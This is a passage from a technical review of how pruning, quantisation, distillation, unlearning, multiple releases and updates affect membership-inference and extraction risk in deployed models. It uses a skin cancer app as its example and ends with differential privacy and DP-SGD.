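Removing 60% in five rounds means removing about 17% of what remains each time. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned models for up to 21 passes over the data after each of five pruning rounds, or up to 105 extra passes. Eight attacks were more accurate on these models than on models pruned once. Training longer without pruning also raised the share of members that LiRA found, which supports the view that reusing the data is a large part of the problem.

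They then tried limiting the reuse. Each pass of fine-tuning used only part of the training data, and the selection shifted from one pass to the next:

| Dataset | Members found at 1% false positives, ordinary fine-tuning | The same, limited reuse | Model accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | The same, limited reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 2.3% | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.4% | 16.0% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
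| Location | 48.3% | 20.0% | 65.1% | 64.3% |

Limited reuse helped a great deal, but a model that still exposes 20% of its members at this error rate is hardly safe. A reviewer of version C should ask how many rounds of pruning the company used and how many passes followed each one.

Pruning can also reduce how much training text a language model repeats word for word. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed redundant attention heads, the parts of the model that relate each piece of text to earlier ones. This substantially reduced repetition and preserved performance on the benchmark used to choose the heads. But one pruned version of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, still reproduced 473 memorised passages.

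### Two studies of quantisation

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether very low precision is a practical way to protect training data:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised numbers | Weights only | Weights and intermediate values |
| Methods | Three, all post-training | Three post-training, three with further training |
| Precisions | 4, 2 and 1.58 bits | 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits |
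| Attacks | Two forms of LiRA | Six black-box, two white-box |
| Exposure at 4 bits | About the same as the original | Slightly lower in most settings |
| Exposure at the lowest precision | Down by 99.2% in the best-known case | Close to random guessing with most methods |
| Cost at the lowest precision | Moderate on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy collapses with most methods |

The studies agree about the precisions that matter most for phones. In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit models were about as accurate and as exposed as the originals. Fu and colleagues found that 8-bit quantisation had almost no effect, and the earlier CompLeak study found the same. At 4 bits on CIFAR-100, with a 1% false-positive rate, the RMIA attack identified 51.8% of training-set members on the original model and between 42.6% and 50.7% with five of the six quantisation methods. The sixth method,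 BSQ, reduced this to 18.4%, but the best white-box attack still identified 35.3%.

Two of the three quantisation-aware methods, PACT and HAWQ, gave almost no protection on CIFAR-100, where RMIA found 50.7% and 50.1% of members. Version B of the skin cancer app may be similarly exposed, because the company made it in a similar way.

The studies differ most at the lowest precisions. At 1.58 bits, each weight can take only three values (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). On CIFAR-100, compressing a model this far with a method called AdaRound reduced the share of members that LiRA found at 0.1% false positives from 37.65% to 0.31%, while accuracy on new pictures fell from 70.2% to 62.4%. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that two of their methods reduced accuracy to about 1% at 2 bits, which is no better than guessing among 100 kinds of object. They measured this on the training pictures, where a model should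 do best. Such a model reveals little about anyone, but it no longer works well enough to ship.

The studies' results probably differ mainly because of the intermediate values. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. If only the weights are coarse, their rounding errors partly cancel out in the sum, and the next layer receives a precise number. If the software also rounds that sum to one of four levels, the detail is lost and the error carries into later layers. The studies also used different settings, so this may not explain the whole gap. A reviewer should ask for the precision of both the weights and the intermediate values, because "a 2-bit model" could mean either design.

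### How far to trust the 1.58-bit result

A company should not count on getting the protection that the 99.2% fall suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe quantising the model under attack but do not mention quantising the shadow models. If the shadow models kept full precision, the attack was built to recognise the behaviour of an uncompressed model. An attacker who quantised the shadow models in the same way might identify more members of the training set.

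How much a compressed model leaks also depends on the compression method. BRECQ, which adjusts several layers together, kept accuracy at 67.6% on CIFAR-100 at 1.58 bits. But across 100 runs, its models fell into two groups, one of which leaked far more. A company using such a method could test one file, rebuild it with a different random choice, and ship a version that leaks much more than the one it tested.

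Compression reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 kinds of object, AdaRound reduced accuracy from 58% to 33% at 1.58 bits. Keeping the last layer at 8 bits recovered most of the lost accuracy but increased the leakage.

A weak attack can make low precision look safer than it is. On TinyImageNet at 2 bits, the faster version of LiRA found almost no members, but the full attack still found 13.1% of members with one quantisation method and 9.8% with another.

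### The MobileNetV2 exception

Fu and colleagues found one case in which 4-bit quantisation seemed to help a lot. With MobileNetV2, a compact image model designed for phones, trained on the CINIC-10 pictures, RMIA's accuracy fell from 77.8% to between 53.4% and 65.8%, depending on the quantisation method. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

The researchers think quantisation changed the model's outputs in a way that hid which pictures it had been trained on. Before quantisation, MobileNetV2 was noticeably more certain about its training pictures than about new ones. At 4 bits, the two sets of outputs overlapped much more, and the model overfitted less. On ResNet-18, the larger network in the CIFAR-100 tests, the outputs for training and new pictures stayed well apart. Accuracy alone did not predict the difference, so a company can't infer better privacy from a drop in accuracy.

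The exception is smaller than it looks from attack accuracy, which fell almost to guessing in some cases. At a 1% false positive rate, RMIA found 7.8% of members in the original MobileNetV2 and between 4.4% and 6.6% in the 4-bit versions. The best white-box attack found 10.1% in the original and between 5.2% and 7.4% in the 4-bit versions. Both attacks therefore still found more than half as many members in every 4-bit version as in the original. If the skin cancer app uses a MobileNet, its company still has to measure the true positive rate.

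### What theory adds

Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2026), in *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, asked how well the best possible attacker, including one who can read the weights, could infer whose data was used in training. Quantisation limits a model to a finite list of possible versions. Suppose training picks the version with the lowest loss. If that version's loss is far below the others, adding or removing one patient won't change the choice, so the file reveals little about that patient. If several versions are nearly tied, one patient can change which version is picked.

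Their indicator r compares the best version with every other version k on the list, and takes the smallest result:

r = ½ × min over k of (average extra loss of k)² / (variance of that extra loss across records)

For a large number of training records n, the best attacker's advantage over guessing shrinks roughly as fast as e^(−n × r), or faster. If n is 50,000, the variance is 1, and the closest rival is worse by 0.02 on average, then r is 0.0002 and the bound is e^(−10), or about 0.00005. If the rival is worse by only 0.002, the bound is e^(−0.1), or about 0.9, which rules out almost nothing. Using fewer bits tends to leave fewer versions, spaced further apart, which makes r larger.

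The list is far too long to check, so Aubinais and colleagues estimate r from copies of the model saved during training. The indicator is useful for ranking quantisation methods before running a compute-heavy attack, but it doesn't guarantee that any one file is safe. In their synthetic tests, about 15 training runs gave a stable ranking, compared with about 150 for a direct estimate.

They also applied the indicator to small models that predict the properties of molecules. Precisions of 2 bits or more did not improve privacy, while 1.58 bits did but reduced the models' performance by about 10%. This is consistent with a threshold at very low precision, although Zhang and colleagues saw some protection at 2 bits, where AdaRound reduced the share of members found on CIFAR-100 from 37.65% to 21.96%.

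### Quantised language models

Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, tested three families of language models that complete code. They report that 8-bit quantisation significantly reduces privacy risk, but the reduction is only statistically significant. They measured risk as the chance that an attack gives a random example from the training data a higher score than a random example from outside it, so guessing would score 50%. In the Pythia family, the largest change at 8 bits was from 63.95% to 63.82%, which makes no practical difference.

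Compressing to four bits had a larger effect in some cases. The largest fall in that family was from 67.1% to 60.4%, for one attack on a model with 410 million weights. For the most effective attack overall, the average fall was only 1.1%, while the quality of the completed code dropped by about 3%. Like average accuracy, this measure can hide a few badly exposed records.

*Bits and Memories* (2026) tested how quantisation affects word-for-word extraction, which membership inference doesn't measure directly. It found that quantised models lose memorised text faster than they lose general ability. But larger models memorise more, and the paper concludes that memorised data can probably still be extracted from the compressed models that companies ship. It advises companies to test for extraction rather than rely on quantisation to remove private text.

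### Distillation

Distillation can leak information about the original records through the teacher's outputs, even if the student never receives the records themselves. Suppose the teacher memorised an unusual lesion from one patient. When it labels a similar public photograph, its probabilities may reflect that patient's record, and the student learns to copy those probabilities.

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can use a distilled model (the student) to infer whether a record was in the training data of the original model (the teacher). They concluded that distillation alone gives only limited privacy. Their attacks worked even without querying the student on the private records, by using other inputs whose predictions those records strongly influenced. The attacks were strongest when the student's and teacher's data were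 similar, or when the attacker could add records to the teacher's training data.

Duddu and colleagues used distillation to improve networks whose weights and activations could each take only two values. For one network, VGG13, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.6% to 81.6% but also raised attack accuracy from 52.7% to 55.0%. The student trained on the same images as the teacher, so the result doesn't show how much distillation on public data would leak.

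Newer language models are often trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher shows it which next words were more likely. The company may give the teacher private records to help it judge the text. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaky Students* that the student can reveal which records the teacher received. Their attack has the student write new text, then compares the student's probabilities for that text with those of similar models trained without the record being tested. Standard tests, which measure the loss on a fixed reference answer, often missed this leakage. A company that distils a model should therefore count the teacher's records as training data when it tests the student for leaks.

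### How forgotten data comes back

If a patient withdraws consent, a company may try unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of certain records without retraining it. Quantisation can undo this. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. When the methods were designed to keep the model useful, it retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

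The scores below measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage from the books matches the real text. The second row uses one of the unlearning methods:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not tested | 13.6 |

The unlearned model seems to retain nothing from the books at full precision, but at 4 bits it reproduces them far better than a model that was never trained on them.

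Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. Unlearning methods usually change each weight very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and unlearning moves one of them from 0.50 to 0.48. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.467, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 0.498 and 0.482, so the change remains.

*QUAIL* (2026) describes changes smaller than half a quantisation step as lost. More exactly, a small change survives if it happens to push the weight past the midpoint between two levels. If the weights are spread evenly, the share that move to a new level is about:

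share = size of the change / quantisation step

Changing a weight by 0.001 alters its rounded value in less than 1% of cases at 4 bits and about 13% at 8 bits. More advanced quantisation methods, which use sample data to reduce rounding errors, did not prevent the return of text the model had been made to forget.

Shipping an 8-bit file doesn't fully solve the problem, because anyone who copies it can round the weights again. If the 8-bit file still contains the small changes that suppress the forgotten text, rounding it to 4 bits may remove them. The company should try this itself before release.

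Researchers have proposed unlearning methods that make larger changes to fewer weights. With one unlearning method, the version by Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept the match with the books at zero after 4-bit quantisation, but the model also lost some of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) sets a minimum size for each change so that it survives rounding. It also notes that researchers still usually check unlearning only at full precision, immediately after training. Those checks can miss knowledge that returns after quantisation, so a company that ships a 4-bit model has to test that version.

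### A test for the file that ships

The company should run this test on each version of the skin cancer app:

1. **Get the file from a phone.** Copy the model from the finished app, including any adapter. Record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, so that everyone can confirm which file the results describe.
2. **List every step that made it, with its data.** Anyone whose record influenced any step counts as a member, even if the company used the record only to set the quantisation ranges. Zhang and colleagues set the ranges with 1,024 pictures from the original training set, which avoids exposing anyone new.
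3. **Check that the test matches the app.** Run the same photographs through the test software and the app on each main type of phone. If the outputs differ, the phone may be rounding the intermediate values differently, and the test should copy that.
4. **Compress the shadow models too.** Repeat the whole process for each one, with the same pruning rounds, further training and precision. For version A this adds little time. For version C it could double the cost, since five rounds of 21 passes add 105 passes to an initial training run of perhaps 100.
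5. **Attack the original and the compressed file.** Run the same black-box and white-box attacks on both, with the same members and outsiders, and report the true positive rate at 0.1% false positives, overall and for unusual patients. With 5,000 members and a rate of 8%, chance alone typically shifts the result by about 0.4 percentage points, so a smaller difference between the files means little.
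6. **Measure accuracy on new patients.** A version that leaks less because it misses melanomas is not an improvement. Accuracy on the training photographs would not show this reliably.
7. **Look for text and forgotten records.** For a language model, check whether it completes known secrets from the training data. If the company has used unlearning, compare the shipped file with a model retrained without the deleted records, then round the file to 4 bits and test it again.
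8. **Ship the tested file.** If an engineer rebuilds it, even with the same settings, compare the hashes. If they differ, repeat the attacks on the new file.

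## Counting every version that is released

A company that tests each file separately can still miss a leak, because an attacker can compare several files made from the same training data. For example, an attacker with versions A, B and C of the skin cancer app can run a patient's photograph through all three and compare the predictions. The differences can reveal more about the patient than any one prediction.

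### How one model becomes many files

Phones vary too much for one model file to suit them all. tianpan.co's *On-Device AI Needs a Fleet Manager, Not a Model Card* (2026), an engineer's blog post, counts about five Android chip makers, four or five generations of AI processor and several memory sizes, which combine to make hundreds of kinds of device. Few companies would build hundreds of models, but app stores make it easy to ship a handful. With Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, a developer can send one model to a particular type of phone, another to phones with at least 6 GB of memory, and none to the rest. Google's *Device targeting (beta)* also lets the developer choose by the phone's main chip.

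Updates add more files. If the skin cancer company retrains all three versions every three months, it will have released 24 files after two years. Converting a model for both iPhones and Android phones can add more if the two formats round the weights differently. Some developers also publish the uncompressed original. TCL Research Europe, for example, offers an image classifier in its original form and at three levels of pruning, as Li, Gao and colleagues note in *CompLeak*.

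### Comparing two versions

CompLeak, which Li and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, is a set of membership inference attacks that can use several versions of a model. It works because compression affects members and outsiders differently. When the researchers pruned 40% of the weights of a MobileNetV2 classifier, for instance, its predictions changed more for members than for outsiders. To attack an original model and one compressed version, they take these steps:

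1. Train a shadow model on part of a collection of similar pictures, then compress it in the same way as the real one.
2. Run the whole collection through both shadow models and record the probability of every label.
3. Sort the original's probabilities from highest to lowest, put the compressed model's in the same order, and join the two lists.
4. Train a classifier to recognise from the joined lists which pictures were members.
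5. Run the target picture through the two real models and give the joined list to that classifier.

The main example is VGG16, an image classifier, trained on the 100 kinds of object in Mini-ImageNet. A simple loss-based attack was right 56.7% of the time on the original model and 52.9% on a version with 90% of the weights pruned. CompLeak, which used both models, was right 79.9% of the time.

That comparison exaggerates the gain, because RMIA, a stronger attack, was right 66.9% of the time using the original model alone. The second model still adds 13 percentage points, and it matters more at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, RMIA found 3.4% of the members, while CompLeak found 25.5%.

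The 8-bit version shows the risk more clearly. On its own, it leaked about as much as the original, and RMIA identified 3.2% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. Together, the two models exposed 81.0%. A company that tested them separately would have concluded that releasing the second model added no risk.

The gain varies greatly between models. The table compares the best reported attack on either file alone with the best attack on both:

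| Model and training data | Compressed version | Accuracy, one file | Accuracy, both | Members found at 0.1% false positives, one file | The same, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Mini-ImageNet | 8-bit | 66.9% | 91.1% | 3.4% | 81.0% |
| VGG16, Mini-ImageNet | 90% pruned | 66.9% | 79.9% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 40% pruned | 67.2% | 92.1% | 5.4% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 60% pruned | 70.9% | 72.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
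| BERT, film reviews | 6 layers removed | 83.7% | 85.6% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 1 layer removed | 79.6% | 80.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

Only the VGG16 rows include RMIA, so the gain for MobileNetV2 may be smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues suggest that compression causes larger differences on more complex pictures. Another possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 model already classified 99.9% of its training pictures correctly, so further training during compression had little left to change. The figures were 91.7% for Mini-ImageNet and 78.9% for Tiny-ImageNet.

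Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, to rate the sentiment of reviews. Adding an 8-bit version to the original lowered the attack's accuracy to 78.8% for BERT and 76.7% for GPT-2. These 8-bit versions had no further training, unlike the 8-bit VGG16, which went through quantisation-aware training. The researchers doubt that their method would work on large language models that write text, because membership inference on those is often close to guessing.

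Fu and colleagues likewise expect little gain from comparing versions when quantisation hardly changes a model's behaviour, as with their 6-bit ResNet-18. This seems right for post-training quantisation, so an attacker who has the original model probably gains little from version A of the skin cancer app. But because the two behave so similarly, an attacker can compare version A, instead of the original, with versions B and C, which both had further training on the patients' photographs. CompLeak did not test that combination, so the company should test it.

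### Comparing many versions

When there are several compressed versions, CompLeak compares each one with the original as before, then trains a final classifier on all the comparison results and the loss from each compressed version. The comparisons add information because their results often differ. On VGG16, the comparisons using the 80% and 90% pruned versions gave different answers for about 22% of pictures.

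At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 40.2% of members using the original model and one pruned version. Adding a second, third and fourth pruned version raised this to 44.8%, 54.0% and 61.3%. With the original and eight compressed versions (four pruned, three clustered and one 8-bit), the attack identified 95.7%.

Without the original, the same eight versions exposed only 8.8%. The four pruned versions exposed 2.6%, less than the 3.4% that RMIA found using one of them. Keeping the uncompressed model private therefore appears to matter more than limiting the number of compressed versions. A company can expose the original model without publishing its weights, for example by serving the oldest phones from a server that runs it and returns full probabilities.

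Li and colleagues also tested whether any second model would have helped the attack as much. They trained four more uncompressed models with different learning rates, numbers of passes over the data and random starting points. Attacks using the original and one of these duplicates reached at most 72.7% accuracy, compared with up to 91.1% for the original and the 8-bit version, so compression accounts for most of the gain. But a duplicate still raised the share of training-set members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate to as much as 16.6%, so releasing another model trained on the same data also adds risk.

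### Why another model can't weaken the best attack

In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues study several models trained on the same dataset for different tasks, such as diagnosing skin lesions and estimating the patient's age. They measure an attacker's advantage as the share of members the attacker flags minus the share of outsiders the attacker flags.

Suppose the best attack on three models flags 40% of members and 10% of outsiders, an advantage of 30 percentage points. If the company releases a fourth model, the attacker can ignore it and repeat the same attack, so the best attack on four models must have an advantage of at least 30 points. This holds for any models, including compressed versions and updates. The 8-bit version of BERT made CompLeak less accurate because CompLeak used it badly, and a better attacker would have ignored it.

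Another model helps an attacker less the more its evidence overlaps with the rest. If the models' signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose 1% of candidate photographs are members of the training set, and each of three models gives a ratio of 10 for a particular photograph. One model raises the probability that the photograph is a member from 1% to about 9%, and all three raise it to 91%.

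Models trained on the same records usually overlap. For k models, Huang, Li and colleagues give this amplification formula:

α = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ ρᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is how strongly model i leaks on its own, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the signals of models i and j. A model's correlation with itself is 1. For four equally leaky models with w = 1 and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair:

α = 4² / (4 + 12 × 0.3) = 16 / 7.6 ≈ 2.1

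With no correlation, α would be 4, and with a correlation of 0.9 it would be 1.08. With a correlation of 0.3, α cannot exceed 3.3, however many models the company releases.

An α of 2.1 means that the square of the gap between members and outsiders, measured in standard deviations, is multiplied by 2.1, so the gap grows by a factor of √2.1, or about 1.45. The number of members an attacker finds grows by a different factor. If the signals follow bell curves and the gap was 1 before, the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate rises from about 1.8% to 5.1%.

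The formula has two weaknesses. The proof sets each model's leakage equal to the random variation in its signal and treats this as a harmless rescaling. But rescaling a signal changes both by the same factor, so it can't make them equal. The formula also assumes that the attacker adds the signals, which is not always best. Suppose training on a photograph raises its score by 2 points in the original model and 1 point in the pruned version, while some photographs score 10 points higher than others in both. Adding the scores leaves the 10-point variation in place. Subtracting them removes it, leaving a difference of 1 for photographs used in training and 0 for the rest. This may be why CompLeak gains so much from two nearly identical models, where the formula predicts hardly any gain.

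### Different tasks, same patients

The experiment by Huang, Li and colleagues that comes closest to the skin cancer app used HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions. They trained one model to diagnose the lesion, one to estimate the patient's age and one to identify the lesion's location on the body. Attacks on the individual models were right 65.7% of the time for the diagnosis model, 51.6% for the age model and 74.8% for the location model. A combined attack was right 80.6% of the time. The age model would have passed almost any privacy test on its own, but its outputs contributed a little to the combined attack.

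Results on other data were similar. Accuracy rose from 73.4% with the best single model to 86.9% with all three models trained on the same photographs of faces. It rose from 78.7% to 86.4% with three versions of Qwen3-1.7B, each fine-tuned through its own adapter on the same blog posts. When a phone holds one base model and several adapters, each adapter therefore counts as another release.

When the researchers increased the number of models from three to six on another set of faces, the chance that a random member scored higher than a random outsider rose from 65.6% to 78.2%. But at a strict threshold of 0.1% false positives, a combined attack on three of these models using RMIA found 1.7% of members, slightly fewer than the 1.8% found by attacking the leakiest model alone.

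The evidence that less similar tasks leak more together is also weaker than it looks. The researchers paired a model that recognises gender with six others, and the gain in leakage was generally larger when the two models represented faces more differently. But ranking the six partners by how much each leaked on its own gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the gain, so the experiment can't show which of the two factors explains it.

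### Updates and the newest patients

An update can expose the people whose data it adds. Suppose a clinic publishes the average age of 999 patients as 50.00, then adds one patient and publishes a new average of 50.03. Anyone who has both averages, but not someone who has only one, can work out that the new patient is 80, because 1,000 × 50.03 − 999 × 50.00 = 80.

Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, tested the same idea on trained models by comparing a record's score before and after an update. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures of clothing and updated it with 10 more. The best attack on the updated model alone was right 52% of the time about which pictures were new, and comparing the two models raised this to 79%. When the update had 320 new pictures, the comparison was right 70% of the time, so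 records in the smaller update were at greater risk.

The kind of data added in an update also affects the privacy risk. In one test, an attack's accuracy rose from 56% to 69% when the update contained more pictures unlike the original ones, such as cars when the originals were aeroplanes. The model has to change more to learn unfamiliar examples, and may overfit them. If the skin cancer company adds 50 patients with darker skin because the app works badly for them, those 50 could be the most exposed people in the dataset.

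A series of updates can also reveal when someone's data was added. After eight updates to an image classifier, Jagielski and colleagues could correctly tell whether a picture was in the updates, and in which one, 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With medical data, that could reveal roughly when a patient was ill.

Retraining on all the data usually leaked less than retraining on only the new records when the update was small, but not when it was large. The crossover point depended on the dataset, so the company has to measure it.

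### What an attacker with the files already has

These attacks rest on assumptions that sound demanding for an outsider who can only query a server. Someone who has copied the files meets several of them automatically:

| Assumption | Does an attacker with the files meet it? |
|---|---|
| Knows the model's structure | Yes |
| Sees the probability of every label | Yes, even if the app shows only the top label |
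| Knows the compression settings | Mostly. The file shows the bits per weight, the number of clusters and the share of zeros, but not how long the company fine-tuned the model |
| Has similar data for shadow models | No |
| Knows the correct label for the target | Only if they know the patient's diagnosis |
| Has the uncompressed original | Not from the phones, unless one version is nearly identical to it |
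| The model overfits | This depends on how the company trained it |

The attacker's main obstacle is getting data similar to the company's. The researchers split one dataset between the company and the attacker, so the attacker's pictures matched perfectly. An insurer's photographs would come from different cameras and patients, so the attack would probably work less well. Public collections such as HAM10000 make similar data easier to get for skin lesions than for most medical conditions.

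The risk also depends on whether the attacker can see confidence scores. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an earlier version doesn't help an attacker who sees only whether each prediction is right or wrong. But Huang, Li and colleagues managed without confidence scores by adding noise to each picture 30 times and measuring how often the labels changed. On three face models, members scored higher than non-members 77.5% of the time.

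Reducing overfitting limits how much a pruned version helps an attacker, at least within one dataset. On CIFAR-10, a pruned version improved CompLeak's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points when the original model was 29 points more accurate on training pictures than on new ones. When that gap was 10 points, the improvement was only 0.7 points. The gap doesn't reliably predict the improvement across datasets, though. It was about 18 points on Mini-ImageNet, where comparing versions worked far better than on CIFAR-10.

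### What to count before the next release

The company should list everything already available that learned from any of the same patients:

- All compressed versions and past updates, including withdrawn ones, since an attacker may have kept them. An identical file on more phones counts once.
- Models for other tasks and all adapters, even those that leak almost nothing on their own.
- Students distilled from any of these models.
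- Any way to use the uncompressed model, such as published weights or a server that returns probabilities.
- Models that other organisations trained on the same photographs. The hospitals may have supplied them to a second company, so it is worth asking.

The company should then attack the new file together with the whole list, using the same members and outsiders as before. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 24 files already make 276 pairs. A reasonable minimum is to add one attack on the new file and the version it replaces, and one on the new file and the least compressed version available. The company should also run the strongest attack on each file alone, because combined attacks sometimes do worse. It should judge the release by the highest true positive rate that any of these attacks reaches at 0.1% false positives, and calculate a separate result for patients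 whose data is new in this update.

If the new file raises that rate noticeably, the company can consider whether it needs the file. For example, giving version B to the oldest phones would make them slower but avoid releasing version C.

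## Reducing what the model has learned before it ships

A company that ships a model to millions of phones should assume that the weights will become public, so the only lasting way to protect patients is to limit what the weights contain about them. Before release, the company can leave some records out of the training data, limit how much the model learns from each of the rest, and compress the model without using the records again.

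### Leaving records out

A record left out of training cannot leak from the weights. The skin cancer company can crop each photograph to the lesion, which removes most tattoos and birthmarks, and drop photographs that add little. Google filtered certain personal information out of the training text for its small language model VaultGemma (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Microsoft substituted a placeholder for names and other entities in the training text for its SwiftKey phone keyboard (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*).

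Filtering alone is not enough. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which simple anonymisation gave too little protection. If a photograph was cropped before training, an insurer with the original can crop it the same way and then run membership inference.

Removing duplicates also helps, because a repeated record has more influence on the weights. If a hospital supplies five nearly identical photographs of one mole, that patient can have up to five times the usual influence. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes, but near-copies require software that compares the images themselves. Even careful companies keep some repeats. Google's sampling could include a document in VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources.

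A language model often doesn't need personal facts in its weights. A clinic's app can keep a patient's details in a database on the phone and add the relevant ones to the prompt. SwiftKey supplements its shared model with a separate one that adapts to each user, so the shared model doesn't need to contain anyone's personal vocabulary.

Patients with rare lesions are among the easiest to detect in the training data, but leaving out their records would make the app work worse for people like them. For the records it needs, the company can limit how much any one of them affects the model.

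### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a company releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one patient is in D and not in D′. A training method M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

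The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. If ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 1.1 times as likely with the patient's data as without it, apart from the small allowance δ. A lower ε means more privacy. δ has to be tiny because publishing one random record out of n satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, according to lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy project. With 50,000 patients, δ should be far below 1/50,000, or 0.00002.

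The definition also limits membership inference:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This applies to every possible attack, including white-box attacks that nobody has invented yet. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, and with a negligible δ, it gives:

| ε | e^ε | Most members that any attack can find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
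| 8 | 2,981 | no useful limit |
| 14 | 1.2 million | no useful limit |

Real attacks usually find far fewer members than the limit allows, because the limit holds even against an attacker who knows every other record and targets the most exposed patient.

A reviewer should ask whether the privacy guarantee covers all of a person's data or only each record. If the company protects each photograph with an ε of 2, the guarantee for a patient with five photographs could be as weak as an ε of 10. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence separately, even when sequences are repeated, so a text that appears in seven sequences has weaker protection. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the patients as a group, such as how many had melanoma.

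### How DP-SGD works

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training in three ways:

1. **Clip.** For each example in a randomly chosen batch, the program calculates the gradient g separately. If its length exceeds a limit C, the program shrinks it to C: clipped g = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C).
2. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C for each weight, and divides by the batch size. It then updates the weights as usual. σ is the noise multiplier.
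3. **Keep account.** After each step, the program updates the total ε spent so far. Training stops when it reaches the budget.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1 and a photograph of a rare lesion produces a gradient of length 12. Clipping reduces the length to 1, so that photograph cannot move the sum of the gradients further than any other photograph can, and the added noise then hides whether it was in the training data.

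The noise also hides part of what the company wants the model to learn. With σ = 1 and two million weights, the noise has a total length of about √2,000,000, or 1,414. A batch of 1,000 clipped gradients adds up to at most 1,000, which is less than the noise. With 20,000 photographs per batch, the gradients can add up to 20,000 while the noise stays the same, so private training works best with very large batches. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences each. Google Research's blog post *VaultGemma* adds that the noise makes training less stable and more expensive.

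Adding up the ε of every step greatly overstates the total, because each batch contains only a random share q of the data and the noise in different steps partly averages out. Abouelenin and colleagues cite a result that the total over k steps grows roughly as q × ε × √k. With batches of 1,000 from 50,000 photographs and 10,000 steps, the total is about 0.02 × 100 = 2 times the ε of one step, rather than the 10,000 times that addition gives.

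Companies don't need to write this software themselves. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents JAX Privacy, the open-source library that Google used for VaultGemma.

### Compression and the privacy budget

A differentially private model keeps its privacy guarantee after quantising if the quantising step uses no private data. This follows from the post-processing rule, which *Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) states for any further step that doesn't use the raw data again. If the company trains its classifier with an ε of 2 and then rounds the weights to make version A, version A also has an ε of 2.

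The rule is especially useful for a company that ships several compressed versions of a model. If the company makes them all from one private model without using the patients' photographs again, the versions together still have an ε of 2, even if the uncompressed original also leaks. An attacker who compares the versions, as in CompLeak, is only processing the same private model further.

Processing the patients' photographs again uses up more of the privacy budget. Even if the company uses them only to choose the rounding ranges, one patient's extreme value can end up in the file. The company can avoid this by using public pictures instead. Quantisation-aware training on the patients' photographs also needs DP-SGD. Without it, version B has no privacy guarantee, however carefully the company trained the original. Fu and colleagues used DP-SGD in both stages for methods that involve further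 training.

When a company uses the same data several times, the ε and δ values each add up. *DPMLBench* (2023), a comparison of private training methods, calls this the most straightforward way to calculate the total. Suppose the original has an ε of 2, version A adds nothing, and the further training for versions B and C adds 1 each. The three versions together have an ε of 4. If the company repeats everything from scratch every three months, the total ε for a patient whose data it uses each time reaches 32 after two years. To keep that total at 4, the company would have to limit each round to 0.5. More precise accounting gives lower totals, but they still grow with every round.

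### Private pruning and distillation

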